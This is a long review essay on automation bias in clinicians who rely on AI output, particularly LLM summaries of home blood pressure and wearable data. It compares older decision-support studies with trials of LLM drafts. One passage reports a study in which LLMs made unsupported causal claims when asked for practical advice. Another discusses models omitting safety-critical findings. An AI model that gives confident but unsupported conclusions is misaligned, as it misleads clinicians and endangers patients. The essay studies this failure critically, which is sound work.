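Research on AI tools for clinicians has produced mixed results. The reasons are often unclear, as Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Experience with the task is the most consistent influence. It reduced the effect of wrong advice on radiologists, on radiology residents and on fellows reading heart tracings. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far experts moved towards the AI's estimate on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average was about 0.5, and their model predicts that people with more than 15 years of experience would score 0.18 lower than those with less than five.

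Findings differ on how much protection experience offers. Advanced residents resisted almost all of the wrong estimates, but very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The two tasks differed in difficulty and in how obvious the errors were, which may explain the different results. In Goddard's study, GPs with more years in practice changed their answers less often, but when only harmful changes were counted, the difference could have been due to chance.

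Experience with the software may instead make people less watchful, as happened in one monitoring study that Goddard describes. Clinicians may also lose skills they no longer practise. Sánchez cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations done without AI before their centres introduced it, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the fall.

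Goddard considers trust perhaps the strongest influence, especially when people trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. GPs who trusted her simulated software changed more of their answers, although the increase in harmful changes was not statistically significant. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, wrong advice about chest X-rays reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether the researchers attributed it to AI or to a human expert.

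The Medical Republic's *Do AI doctors dream of electric patients?* reports Gaube and colleagues' explanation for this result, which is that physicians given a suggested diagnosis test whether it is correct instead of looking at the evidence from scratch. Participants in the cardiac rehabilitation study described using LLM summaries in much the same way, which makes omitted facts easy to overlook.

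The effect of time pressure is less clear. Rosbach and colleagues gave the experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts made harmful changes across the 25% line equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. But under time pressure they moved slightly further towards the AI's estimates, and when they made a harmful change, their answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points instead of 19. With so few cases, this could be chance. A countdown also differs from the pressure of a full waiting room.

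Studies also disagree about the effect of workload. Most of the studies in Goddard's review suggest that people depend more on software when they are busy or the task is complex, but in one study, harder trials seemed to make people inspect the data more closely. Lyell and colleagues interrupted the students during some cases and found no effect on automation bias. However, the cases stayed on the screen, so the students could easily resume them. A clinician who takes a phone call halfway through a patient's charts may find it harder to resume.

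Attempts to reduce automation bias have had mixed success. Two studies in Goddard's review found that holding people accountable for their decisions made them more vigilant. In a third, external pressure made no difference, but people who felt accountable made fewer errors. *Check the box!*, an article about AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which participants did better after researchers told them about the bias and encouraged them to check. Having a second person in the cockpit didn't help. Goddard cites another study that suggested training had no effect.

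It may be easier to change how software presents its output than to change the people who use it. In Goddard's review, clinicians were more likely to follow wrong advice when it was prominent on the screen. People relied on advice more appropriately when each piece came with a current confidence level, instead of one fixed rating for the whole system. In another study, imperfect software did less harm when it described a situation than when it recommended an action. For the patient with high morning readings, this would favour "mornings averaged 150, evenings 116" over "continue current treatment". However, each of these findings rests on only one or two experiments, and some are from aviation.

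## Which of those findings carry over to generated text

Whether these findings apply to summaries of home readings depends partly on which part of the clinician's work the software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides that work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A home monitor that uploads its readings gathers information. Software that averages the readings and compares the result with a threshold analyses them. Software that suggests a higher dose helps choose an action, and an insulin pump that adjusts its own flow carries out an action.

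Researchers still sort clinical software this way. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of tools that check patients' medication lists, treats compiling the list as gathering, spotting discrepancies as analysis, and resolving them as decision-making.

Most of the older tools advise on a decision. A prescribing alert, for example, warns against an order the clinician is about to place. The diagnosis printed on a heart tracing is, strictly speaking, analysis, but it suggests a treatment so directly that doctors can take it as advice. A summary of home readings mostly analyzes the data and leaves the decision to the clinician.

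Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in which more automation generally improved people's performance while it worked and worsened it when it failed. The harm from failure seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, so summaries that only present information could be safer. But Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex work, because they think simple and complex systems are fundamentally different.

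There is also reason to expect the opposite, because a clinician can compare bad advice with her own reading of the data, but when the analysis is bad, that reading may itself come from the summary. She can then reason correctly from an average of 133 and still fail the patient. The older finding that wrong output makes people do worse therefore still applies despite the difference in stage, but the effect could be larger or smaller for summaries.

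### One fault in an alert, a score and a paragraph

Suppose a clinic's software averages each patient's week of blood pressure readings and then works only from that average. For the patient with high mornings, the same fault would look quite different in three kinds of output:

| Output | What the clinician sees | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, set to appear at a weekly average of 135 or more | Nothing | The patient needed an alert |
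| Score for blood pressure control | "Good" | The right answer was "poor" |
| Narrative summary | "Home pressure averaged 133, below the 135 threshold", among other sentences | No sentence is false |

The missing alert resembles an unmarked cancer on a mammogram, and the score resembles a wrong diagnosis on an ECG. Researchers have studied both kinds of failure and can count them by comparing the output with a list of patients who needed action. The generated paragraph would pass a fact-check, but nothing in it would prompt a reader to compare mornings with evenings.

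### Why the cause might be the same

The best reason to expect older findings to carry over to generated text is that they may share a cause. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces them to attention. Researchers had usually studied automation bias separately from complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little, but the review argues that the two overlap. It explains that people with several tasks turn their attention away from what the software seems to be handling, so they overlook what it fails to report and follow it when it is wrong. It concludes that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, and that both individuals and teams are prone to it.

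This account does not depend on whether the software produces a beep, a number or a paragraph, because a clinician with a full waiting room has the same reason not to check the readings in each case. It would also explain why some of the medical students opened the drug reference and still missed the dangerous prescription, since people can look at a page without attending to it.

But competing tasks can't be the whole explanation, because, as Rosbach and colleagues also note, automation bias appears in people who have only one task. Perhaps they withhold attention because checking is laborious, which would bring the attention account close to the view that the effort of checking matters most. The attention account gives grounds to worry about summaries in general, but no reason to expect polished prose to do more harm than "Average 133; below threshold".

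### Dozens of claims instead of one

In most of the older experiments, the software made one claim per case. A radiologist who followed a wrong suggested category was wrong by definition, because the suggestion and the answer used the same scale. A summary might contain 30 claims, most of them correct. A wrong step count may not affect the decision, and a correct sentence about morning readings may keep a clinician from being misled by a wrong average. So the large falls in accuracy after software suggested a single wrong diagnosis can't be used even as rough estimates for summaries.

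Research on LLMs doesn't supply a replacement figure either. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on LLM-written second opinions, notes that in recent meta-analyses, clinicians with LLM help did better, on average, on several measures of diagnosis. But the size of the gain varied with the model, study design and type of case, and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

The benefits of older tools are just as hard to transfer to generated text. In one trial Sánchez describes, software that marked suspicious spots during colonoscopy raised the share of examinations that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that he found, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Interpreting months of home data seems closer to open-ended diagnosis than to spotting growths.

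A summary with more claims is also more likely to contain a mistake and takes longer to check. Suppose a summary makes 30 claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong. About 26% of such summaries will contain at least one mistake. If each claim takes ten seconds to check, the whole summary takes five minutes, a quarter of a 20-minute consultation. A single alert with the same error rate would be wrong 1% of the time and take ten seconds to check. The finding that people check less when checking takes more effort should therefore carry over, probably with a larger effect for long summaries.

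Clinicians reading a summary might have an advantage over those responding to an alert, because finding a mistake in the second sentence is a warning about the other 28. An alert gives no such warning within a single case. Whether clinicians use that warning, or feel that they have now done their checking, is an open question.

### Interruptions, and text that the reader chose to open

The finding that clinicians override most alerts doesn't carry over to summaries, and we can infer little from it about how many wrong sentences they would accept in one. Override rates exist only because alerts interrupt clinicians and make them respond. Clinicians can stop reading a summary and move on without responding, so the software records much the same thing whether they found it useless or convincing.

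Summaries may cause something like alert fatigue, since a clinician who has read fifty summaries of uneventful months will probably skim the next one. Dismissing a false alert avoids the harm it could have done, but skimming a summary may not, because she may still take in "below the 135 threshold" and skip the sentence about missing readings.

Choosing to open a text also changes what the reader wants from it. An alert usually warns a clinician against something she was about to do, while a clinician who opens a summary may be looking for support for her plan. Rahdari and colleagues saw clinicians use a chatbot this way, picking out a single confirming detail. The clinicians engaged more deeply when the researchers presented the LLM as a specialist who needed a formal clinical note from them. The model still produced only text, so how people read it seems to depend a good deal on the setting.

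People also don't always use LLMs to save effort. Rahdari and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which 92 physicians worked on questions about managing patients. Those given GPT-4 scored higher but also spent more time per case.

### Data beside the text, and data that the text replaces

The older experiments with mammograms and heart tracings measured failures to use visible evidence, so their results carry over best to dashboards that show the chart beside the summary.

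Even here the match is imperfect. A radiologist's job requires her to look at the mammogram whatever the software shows, but a clinician doesn't have to look at a year of step counts. If she never opens the chart, even though it is one click away, she is relying on the summary alone, and the older experiments may underestimate what she misses.

Findings about over-reliance don't carry over when the summary replaces the chart altogether, because the clinician has no readings to rely on instead. The share of errors she misses then depends mostly on what the model wrote, and making her more vigilant would do little to lower it.

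### What silence means

Omission errors probably matter more with summaries than with alerts, because a missing finding is harder to interpret. A prescribing system has a list of rules, and a hospital can look up whether it checks for kidney disease, so when no alert appears, the clinician can in principle find out what the software has ruled out. If a summary doesn't mention a difference between mornings and evenings, the model may have compared them and found nothing, never compared them, or found a difference and left it out to keep the text short.

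Readers are likely to choose the reassuring interpretation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that people in conversation draw conclusions from what the other person leaves unsaid. A colleague who had seen seven morning readings of around 150 would have mentioned them, so a reader who expects the same of an LLM will be reassured when its summary doesn't mention any.

*The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a model given a specific task can leave out a safety-critical finding it would otherwise have reported, and that automation bias will then keep the clinician from finding it independently. A model with better test scores could be more dangerous in this respect, because people trust it more even though it is no more likely to report what nobody asked about. The claim about clinicians is a prediction drawn from Goddard's review of automation bias, not a measurement.

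It is reasonable to predict that clinicians will miss problems that a summary leaves out. In the eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers overlooked many more cancers when the AI failed to mark them, even though they had the image in view and knew they were looking for cancer. Of the older findings, the evidence on omission errors seems the most relevant to summaries, and its estimates may well be too low, because a clinician with several months of home data may not know what she is looking for.

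### Errors that vary from one run to the next

Sánchez notes that older decision software gives the same numerical output for the same input, although its accuracy can drift as the patients change. A hospital can measure how often its software for reading heart tracings is wrong and expect a similar figure next month. LLMs are less predictable. Rahdari and colleagues cite a review that lists irreproducible output among the models' limitations, and a study that found them sensitive to the wording of a request and to the amount and order of the information.

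The wording of a request can greatly affect whether a model avoids unsupported causal claims. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four LLMs six business scenarios about companies' use of AI, each containing a correlation too weak to support a causal claim. The models avoided making one in 92% to 100% of responses, depending on the model, when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. Only one of the 200 responses to requests for a concrete recommendation or a rationale remained cautious. A single follow-up sentence asking the model to reconsider the causal relationship restored this caution in 71% to 100% of cases.

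None of Okumura's scenarios was clinical, but home data contain many such correlations. From the same readings, one clinician might get the summary "pressure was higher in the week of poor sleep, though one week can't show why", and another might get "poor sleep raised her pressure". A line of instructions that neither clinician has seen could cause the difference. An error rate for LLM summaries therefore applies only to the combination of model, instructions and data that was tested.

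This weakens some of the older findings on trust. People learn how reliable a system is and adjust how closely they watch it, but this works only if its reliability stays fairly constant. An LLM could be nearly perfect on averages and poor on causes while writing about both in the same voice. Okumura considers this one of the features that distinguish LLM advice from older automated advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people struggle to predict from an LLM's successes in one area how it will do in another. A clinician who has checked twenty averages and found no errors may extend that trust to the sentence about sleep. Trust should therefore still affect how much clinicians rely on a summary, as in the older studies, but it may be a worse guide to when relying on one is safe.

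Developers can reduce the variation by fixing the model version and the instructions, and by storing each summary that a clinician reads. Storage also matters for research. To check the figures in their summaries, Pakianathan and colleagues generated 35 new summaries with the same model, settings and data. This tests the system fairly, but it can't show whether a particular clinician read a wrong number.

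### Errors that look right

Several older experiments used mistakes that an expert could recognise, such as badly wrong cancer risk estimates, which advanced radiology residents resisted. Readers of BT-45's neonatal summaries also complained when the text seemed to contradict itself.

LLM errors often look less odd than those of older software. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), a paper on summaries that staff assessed at Guy's and St Thomas' Hospital, contrasts LLMs with this older software, which assembled summaries from extracts of the record. LLMs may also add unsupported statements, misstate numbers or subtly change which clinical matters seem most important. If a summary gives a patient's home average as 133 when it is really 137, the number looks ordinary but puts her on the wrong side of the threshold.

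Experience should therefore still help clinicians catch errors in generated text, but less than it did with older tools. The difference is only one of degree, because older tools also made plausible mistakes. When a heart-tracing program wrongly printed "atrial fibrillation", doctors often left the error uncorrected.

### Measuring reliance on a text

Researchers can accept the attention account and still think LLMs need new measures. Ibrahim and colleagues expect automation bias to affect LLM users too, and think fluent language could make it worse. But they object that the standard measures of reliance assume a person is accepting or rejecting a piece of advice.

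The simplest measure is agreement, or how often people's final answers match the software's. It counts a clinician as relying on the summary even if she would have reached the same conclusion alone. Researchers can avoid this by asking for an answer before and after the advice and counting how many people switch. For numbers, they can use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

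If a clinician estimates the average at 145 from the chart, then reads "133" and settles on 139, she has moved halfway to 133, so the weight is −6 ÷ −12, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues' scale for the pathology experts worked the same way.

Both of these measures need an answer from the clinician before she reads the summary, but a clinician who opens a summary to avoid studying the chart doesn't have one. Researchers could require one, but they would then be measuring reliance under unusually safe conditions, because she would have already examined the readings. In ordinary use, the summary might have discouraged her from doing that.

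A text can also be partly right. A clinician might accept the average, doubt the sentence about sleep and ignore the rest, and no single number describes that response well. If she can ask the software follow-up questions, as with a chatbot, there may be no clear moment at which she takes its advice. This is much less of a problem with a summary that she reads once before deciding.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors, comparing how often people rely on correct and incorrect statements, recording whether they open the sources, and tracking the outcomes of their decisions. They also argue that evidence of harm from over-reliance on LLMs is limited partly because good measures don't exist. That may be true, but without good measures, there could just as well be little harm to find.

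Some summaries become part of a note that the clinician edits and signs. Signing makes the clinician responsible for the text, which should encourage checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is. But correcting a text takes more work than dismissing an alert, and the report also describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Both effects probably carry over to signed notes, but this evidence doesn't show which would be larger.

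For edited text, Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of a draft people change. This is easy to automate, but it can be misleading. A clinician who rewrites three clumsy sentences and leaves a wrong average in place will seem more critical than one who only corrects the average from "133" to "137".

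## How often clinicians miss errors in text written by language models

Clinicians' edits to a draft tell us more about missed errors when researchers know which errors the draft contained. In the two studies that counted the errors in drafts, clinicians missed from 18% of one kind to 75% of another. Other studies compared finished notes or diagnoses, and their results are harder to interpret.

The texts in these studies were discharge papers, accounts of hospital stays, replies to patients' messages, pre-visit reports and diagnostic advice, not summaries of home readings. No study included clinicians who read the same information as charts, so the results show that clinicians miss errors in LLM text but not whether the prose format is the cause.

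### Discharge papers in a children's emergency department

In the most recent study, clinicians had to check an LLM's account of a particular patient, which makes it one of the studies closest to reading a patient summary. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers at a paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to either a discharge document that staff assembled from a template or one drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covers 117 children, 58 of them with LLM drafts. The study mainly tested whether families understood the documents, and families in the two groups understood them about equally well.

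The researchers also tracked whether clinicians fixed errors in the drafts before signing them. Clinicians removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions, which were statements with no basis in the child's record, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had spelled out wrongly. The signed documents still contained 20 of these 44 errors.

A wrong expansion could get through because it can look normal in a medical document. "MS", for example, can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulphate. Yesil concludes that doctors skim past this sort of error. They may also have noticed some wrong expansions and decided not to correct them, since reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the final records. But 58 documents are too few to rule out rare harm. If one LLM-assisted document in 20 contained a serious error, a sample of this size would have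 about a 5% chance of containing none.

The gap between 18 and 6 would be unlikely to arise by chance if the errors were independent, but they may not have been. A model that misreads a common abbreviation will probably misread it every time, so a single mistake could account for several of the 22.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but they were mostly checking for one kind of error. A hospital that tracked only edits would probably have overestimated how carefully its staff were checking.

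The good result for additions may not carry over to home readings. A doctor who has just examined a child will probably remember whether the child had a rash, so an invented rash would conflict with her memory. But she did not observe a patient's last three months at home, so an invented report of dizziness on several mornings would look wrong only to someone who had read the patient's own records.

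### Accounts of hospital stays

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) used two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays at NYU Langone that lasted four to eight days. Physicians had written one during the patient's care, and an LLM tool generated the other from the notes in the record. The people who read the summaries had not necessarily treated the patients, which makes them more like a clinician looking at someone's home data.

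Ten residents, who are doctors still in training, edited the accounts. They had 10 minutes to review a patient's record and 3 minutes to improve an account, without being told whether a physician or an LLM had written it. Eight senior hospital doctors, who didn't know either, then compared the edited versions in pairs.

The residents changed 31.5% of the LLM text and 44.8% of the physicians' text. Small and colleagues take this as a sign that the LLM accounts were better before editing. Each percentage is the smallest number of single-character changes needed to turn the original into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer one. Correcting a digit barely changes this percentage, as with other measures of how much people edit.

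The senior doctors found slightly more errors in the edited LLM accounts. They saw no difference in accuracy in 129 of 200 comparisons. In 52, they judged that the physician's version had fewer wrong or invented statements, though usually only slightly fewer, and in 19 they preferred the LLM's. The doctors often disagreed about exact ratings, and nobody assessed whether the errors could have harmed a patient.

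Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that LLM drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. It is evidence that more errors remained after editing, but nobody counted the errors beforehand, so we can't tell whether the residents missed a larger share of them. Suppose the LLM accounts started with ten errors and the physicians' accounts with five, and the residents caught 60% of each. Four would remain in the LLM accounts and two in the physicians', even though the residents had checked both equally well.

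Trust in AI can't easily explain the errors that remained, because the residents didn't know which accounts AI had written, though some may have guessed. William Small, who led the study, later told Becker's Hospital Review that AI can "convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct". But the paper lists automation bias as only one of several possible causes, which also include the model's training data, the instructions and the study's design.

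Some of the errors probably came from the way the software handled long records. The models could read only a limited amount of text at once, so the software summarised each note, combined these into daily summaries, and then summarised the differences between days. This often put events in the wrong order, and the senior doctors attributed many of the errors to that and to awkward language. Newer models can read much longer records and no longer need this workaround.

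The senior doctors also rated the LLM accounts more complete after editing, because they more consistently covered why the patient came in, what treatment they received and their condition at discharge. So clinicians can leave out at least as much as an LLM does, and a study that checked only the LLM text for errors would not show this.

A South Korean study by Song, Park and colleagues, *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had a more favourable result for accuracy. Six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without LLM drafts. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports that reviewers rated the assisted notes 4.38 out of 5 for correctness and the unassisted ones 4.20. They also rated the assisted notes more complete, more concise and more useful.

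This is evidence against any general claim that checking an LLM's draft produces worse notes than writing them from scratch. The two studies used different tools and judged accuracy differently, so they don't necessarily conflict. But an average rating can hide a rare, serious error, and neither study planted errors to see how many the physicians would find.

The physicians also seem to have cut some details that the reviewers wanted to keep, since the reviewers gave the unedited LLM drafts 4.34 for completeness and the edited notes 4.23. A clinician who edits a summary can introduce omissions as well as fix them.

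### Draft replies to patients' messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the replies contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty replies on average, and only one physician corrected all four.

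Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors:

- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five flagged the reply about the child, although the signs were in the message they were answering. The reply gave reasonable advice about stomach viruses but didn't mention something much more important in the information the patient had sent. This is probably the closest any of these studies comes to the case of the patient with high morning readings.

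As in the paediatric trial, some physicians edited a faulty reply but left the error in. At least 65% missed each error, but only 35% to 45% sent the faulty replies without changing anything. For each of the four replies, at least four physicians must therefore have changed something else.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound replies may have made the physicians less watchful, as highly reliable systems did in earlier monitoring studies.

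But the study had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so the two-thirds miss rate does not show how much AI increased misses. How much this matters depends on the error. A physician writing her own reply would not inherit the model's misspelling, so if that error reaches the patient, the draft caused it. However, she might well overlook the ketoacidosis even without a draft, just as medical students working without software missed about half of the dangerous prescriptions.

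### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, compared sound LLM text with faulty LLM text, although it tested diagnostic advice rather than patient summaries. In the trial, 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

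Three physicians scored the answers without knowing who had seen which version. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% when the recommendations were sound and 73.3% when half of them were wrong. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

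All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on using LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically, and they still missed errors. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with.

The averages understate the effect of faulty recommendations because they also include cases with sound ones. The physicians' first choice of diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group that saw only sound recommendations and 76.1% in the group that saw both kinds. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both saw sound recommendations, the second group must have been right in about 62% of the cases with faulty ones. That would be a fall of nearly 29 points, though the physicians would still have got most of those cases right.

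NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct answers probably came from physicians who never saw the wrong advice. Part of the gap may also come from losing the benefit of correct advice, as in the mammogram experiments.

NEJM Clinician introduces the trial with the question of how vulnerable physicians are to the "fluency trap", but the trial couldn't measure that because both groups had recommendations in ChatGPT's usual prose. The groups differed in whether the content was right.

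*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial by the same group that tested a remedy. In it, 72 trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained errors in three of the cases for all participants. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three LLMs from different model families.

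The group with these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So physicians can miss fewer errors than they do with the advice alone, even when the text and its errors stay the same. But the cues may not have made them think more critically. A red light is advice from three other AI models, and a physician could score higher by following it instead of examining the case. The light might also have made some physicians more willing to accept correct recommendations. Either effect would improve care while the lights were accurate, but neither would help with an error that all three models missed.

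### Specialists' notes with and without an AI report

The main evidence against automation bias in this setting comes from a much larger trial in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,069 patients who saw 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before the visit, some patients spent about three and a half minutes answering a chatbot's questions, and the chatbot wrote a report for the specialist with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. For the other patients, the specialist received only their age and sex.

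This study is closer to home data than the others in one respect, because the reports were based on information patients supplied themselves. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot alone, compared with 4.4 minutes for patients without a report.

Tao and colleagues tested whether specialists were just adopting the chatbot's conclusions. They trained a program to distinguish 576 notes on patients who had used the chatbot from 300 on patients who hadn't, and it did little better than chance. They also found no significant difference in the text of the histories and examinations, or in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments. They call this "compelling evidence" against specialists directly adopting the chatbot's content.

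This is reasonable evidence that the reports didn't change specialists' notes in an obvious, widespread way. But it doesn't show that specialists caught errors, mainly because nobody planted any or counted those already in the reports. If a report was right, a specialist who copied its diagnosis and one who reached it independently would write much the same note. Counting diagnoses wouldn't reveal a missed error either, because a specialist who accepted one wrong diagnosis and a colleague who made one right diagnosis would each have recorded one.

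The comparison would also miss rare errors. Suppose 2% of the notes contained a dangerous mistake and the specialists accepted all of them. About 12 of the 576 notes would be wrong, each in a different way, and a program looking for a general difference between two large sets would have little to detect. It would also have trouble detecting omissions, because a note that leaves out an allergy looks like a note about a patient who has none.

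The specialists also read the report on the patient's phone, a setup chosen to stop them from pasting it into their notes. A hospital whose software inserts the summary straight into the record can't assume that its notes would be equally unaffected.

The specialists' comments suggest that the reports did influence them. Of the 111 specialists, 72 said the chatbot was useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 particularly valued its suggested diagnoses. Perhaps these suggestions mostly confirmed what the specialists would have concluded anyway. Or the notes may have been too brief to show the influence, since specialists had left the relevant part blank in roughly a quarter to a third of the cases that Tao and colleagues compared with the chatbot's reports.

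In the same comparison, the reports and the notes agreed in about two thirds of cases and openly disagreed in 3% to 6%. The disagreements could be errors that specialists caught or good suggestions that they wrongly rejected, and the agreements could include errors that they accepted. Telling these apart would require independently diagnosing each patient and comparing both documents with that diagnosis.

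### Which errors clinicians catch

Across these studies, clinicians seem best at removing things that don't belong and worse at noticing a wrong item where they expected to see something. They do badly when the text leaves out something important. This ranking is rough because the results below use different denominators. The examples from home data are invented.

| Error | What happened | A similar error in a blood pressure summary |
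|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | Clinicians removed 18 of 22 (Yesil) | "She reported headaches", when she reported none |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | Clinicians corrected 6 of 22 (Yesil) | The evening average appears as the morning average |
| Unrecognised emergency | 5 of 20 physicians flagged it (Medical Economics) | The summary never mentions the high mornings |
| Events in the wrong order | Some remained after editing, number unknown (Small and colleagues) | "Pressure fell after the dose went up", when it fell before |

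One explanation is that each kind of error needs a different check. An addition is a specific claim that a doctor who knows the patient may question straight away. A wrong expansion is also visible in the text, but she has no obvious reason to check it. She can find a left-out fact only by going back to the patient's information without knowing what she is looking for. The online workers in the experiment by Park and colleagues had similar trouble with missing steps.

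The misspelt medicine name doesn't fit this ranking well. It should have looked odd, but most physicians missed it, perhaps because people tend to read the word they expect. A physician could compare the outdated vaccination advice with everything in the patient's record and find no conflict. A summary of home readings could have the same fault if it used a blood pressure threshold that the clinic had since lowered. Links from each sentence to the readings would not reveal the outdated threshold, and the physicians who used CORA had trouble judging sources even when the software displayed them.

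The ranking rests mainly on 44 errors at one hospital and four errors in a simulation, so it could easily change with more data. It also doesn't separate the kind of error from its clinical importance. Clinicians might remove an invented symptom because they could be liable for it, and leave a wrong expansion because the next doctor will understand what was meant. A study that planted additions, substitutions and omissions of equal clinical importance could separate these explanations.

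If the ranking is right, the share of errors that clinicians miss could rise as models improve, even if clinicians stay as watchful. For example, if a model made ten unsupported additions and ten wrong substitutions in every 100 summaries, and clinicians missed them at the rates in the paediatric trial, they would miss about nine of the 20 errors, or 45%. A better model might make one addition and six substitutions. Clinicians would miss between four and five of those seven errors, or about 65%, even though half as many errors would reach patients' records.

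## How often the summaries are wrong, and when they still do more good than harm

If the summaries contain very few errors, clinicians will do little harm even if they miss most of them. In tests on home and wearable data, LLMs have usually got averages right, but they have often left out abnormal readings or suggested causes that the data didn't support. Summaries that are sometimes wrong can still help on average if the correct ones improve enough decisions to outweigh the harm from the wrong ones.

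### Averages and thresholds

After their study of cardiac rehabilitation, Pakianathan and colleagues compared 184 averages in their 35 regenerated summaries with the true values. The mean difference was 3.96%, but the median was only 0.47%, so most averages were very close and a few were well off. Averages for minutes of exercise were the least accurate, with a mean difference of over 10%. Systolic blood pressure was off by 0.76%, or about one point on an average of 133, which matters only for a patient very close to a threshold. The researchers also checked 25 ranges in ten summaries and found no mistakes. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, is now old, and newer models are probably at least as good at this.

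The audit didn't cover labels such as "stage 1", so we can't tell how often the model got them wrong. One participant thought it had, but may have been using a different threshold. The model's instructions used American categories, in which stage 1 starts at 130, while European guidelines usually start it at 140 for readings taken in a clinic.

The audit also couldn't measure omissions. The instructions limited each summary to 200 characters, or about two short sentences, even when it covered a year of exercise, sitting, blood pressure and sleep. The blood pressure data had dates but no times of day, so the summaries could not have included differences between morning and evening readings.

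Results for glucose data are similar. In *A case study on using a large language model*, GPT-4 worked from 14 days of raw readings for people with type 1 diabetes and calculated nine of ten standard measures correctly in all ten cases. Two clinicians then graded its written descriptions. Depending on the task, average scores out of 10 ranged from 8 to 10 for accuracy and from 7.5 to 10 for completeness. Ten cases are too few to reveal rare errors. In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) still describe the evidence comparing such tools with clinicians' own explanations as limited.

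### Abnormal readings that the text leaves out

LLMs do much worse when they have to choose what to mention. In *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring*, Shukla, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to find the abnormal readings in 100 days of heart rate, blood pressure, temperature, sleep and other data from the homes of people with dementia. They then counted how many of these readings the summaries mentioned.

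| What the model received | Abnormal readings mentioned |
|---|---|
| Raw numbers | 0% to 2.1% |
| Averages, ranges and flags for abnormal readings | 18.8% to 36.7% |
| Charts with thresholds marked | 45.7% |

Even the best system left out more than half of the abnormal readings. The models in the second row left out most of them, although they had flags showing which readings were abnormal.

A summary got credit for an abnormality only if it named the measurement and called it abnormal, so "Blood pressure reached 150" would probably not have counted. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro received charts, and it is a stronger model than the fairly small ones that received numbers, so its better result could come from the model rather than the charts. It mentioned every abnormality that lasted more than 30 minutes, but there may have been as few as five such abnormalities, because all the scores on this measure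 are multiples of 20%.

Another LLM rated the clarity of the summaries from 1 to 5. Llama-3-8B, a small model, tied for the highest rating in the test with 4.00 with raw numbers, but it mentioned none of the abnormal readings. Gemini scored 2.71. A hospital that chose between these systems by clarity could have picked one of the worst.

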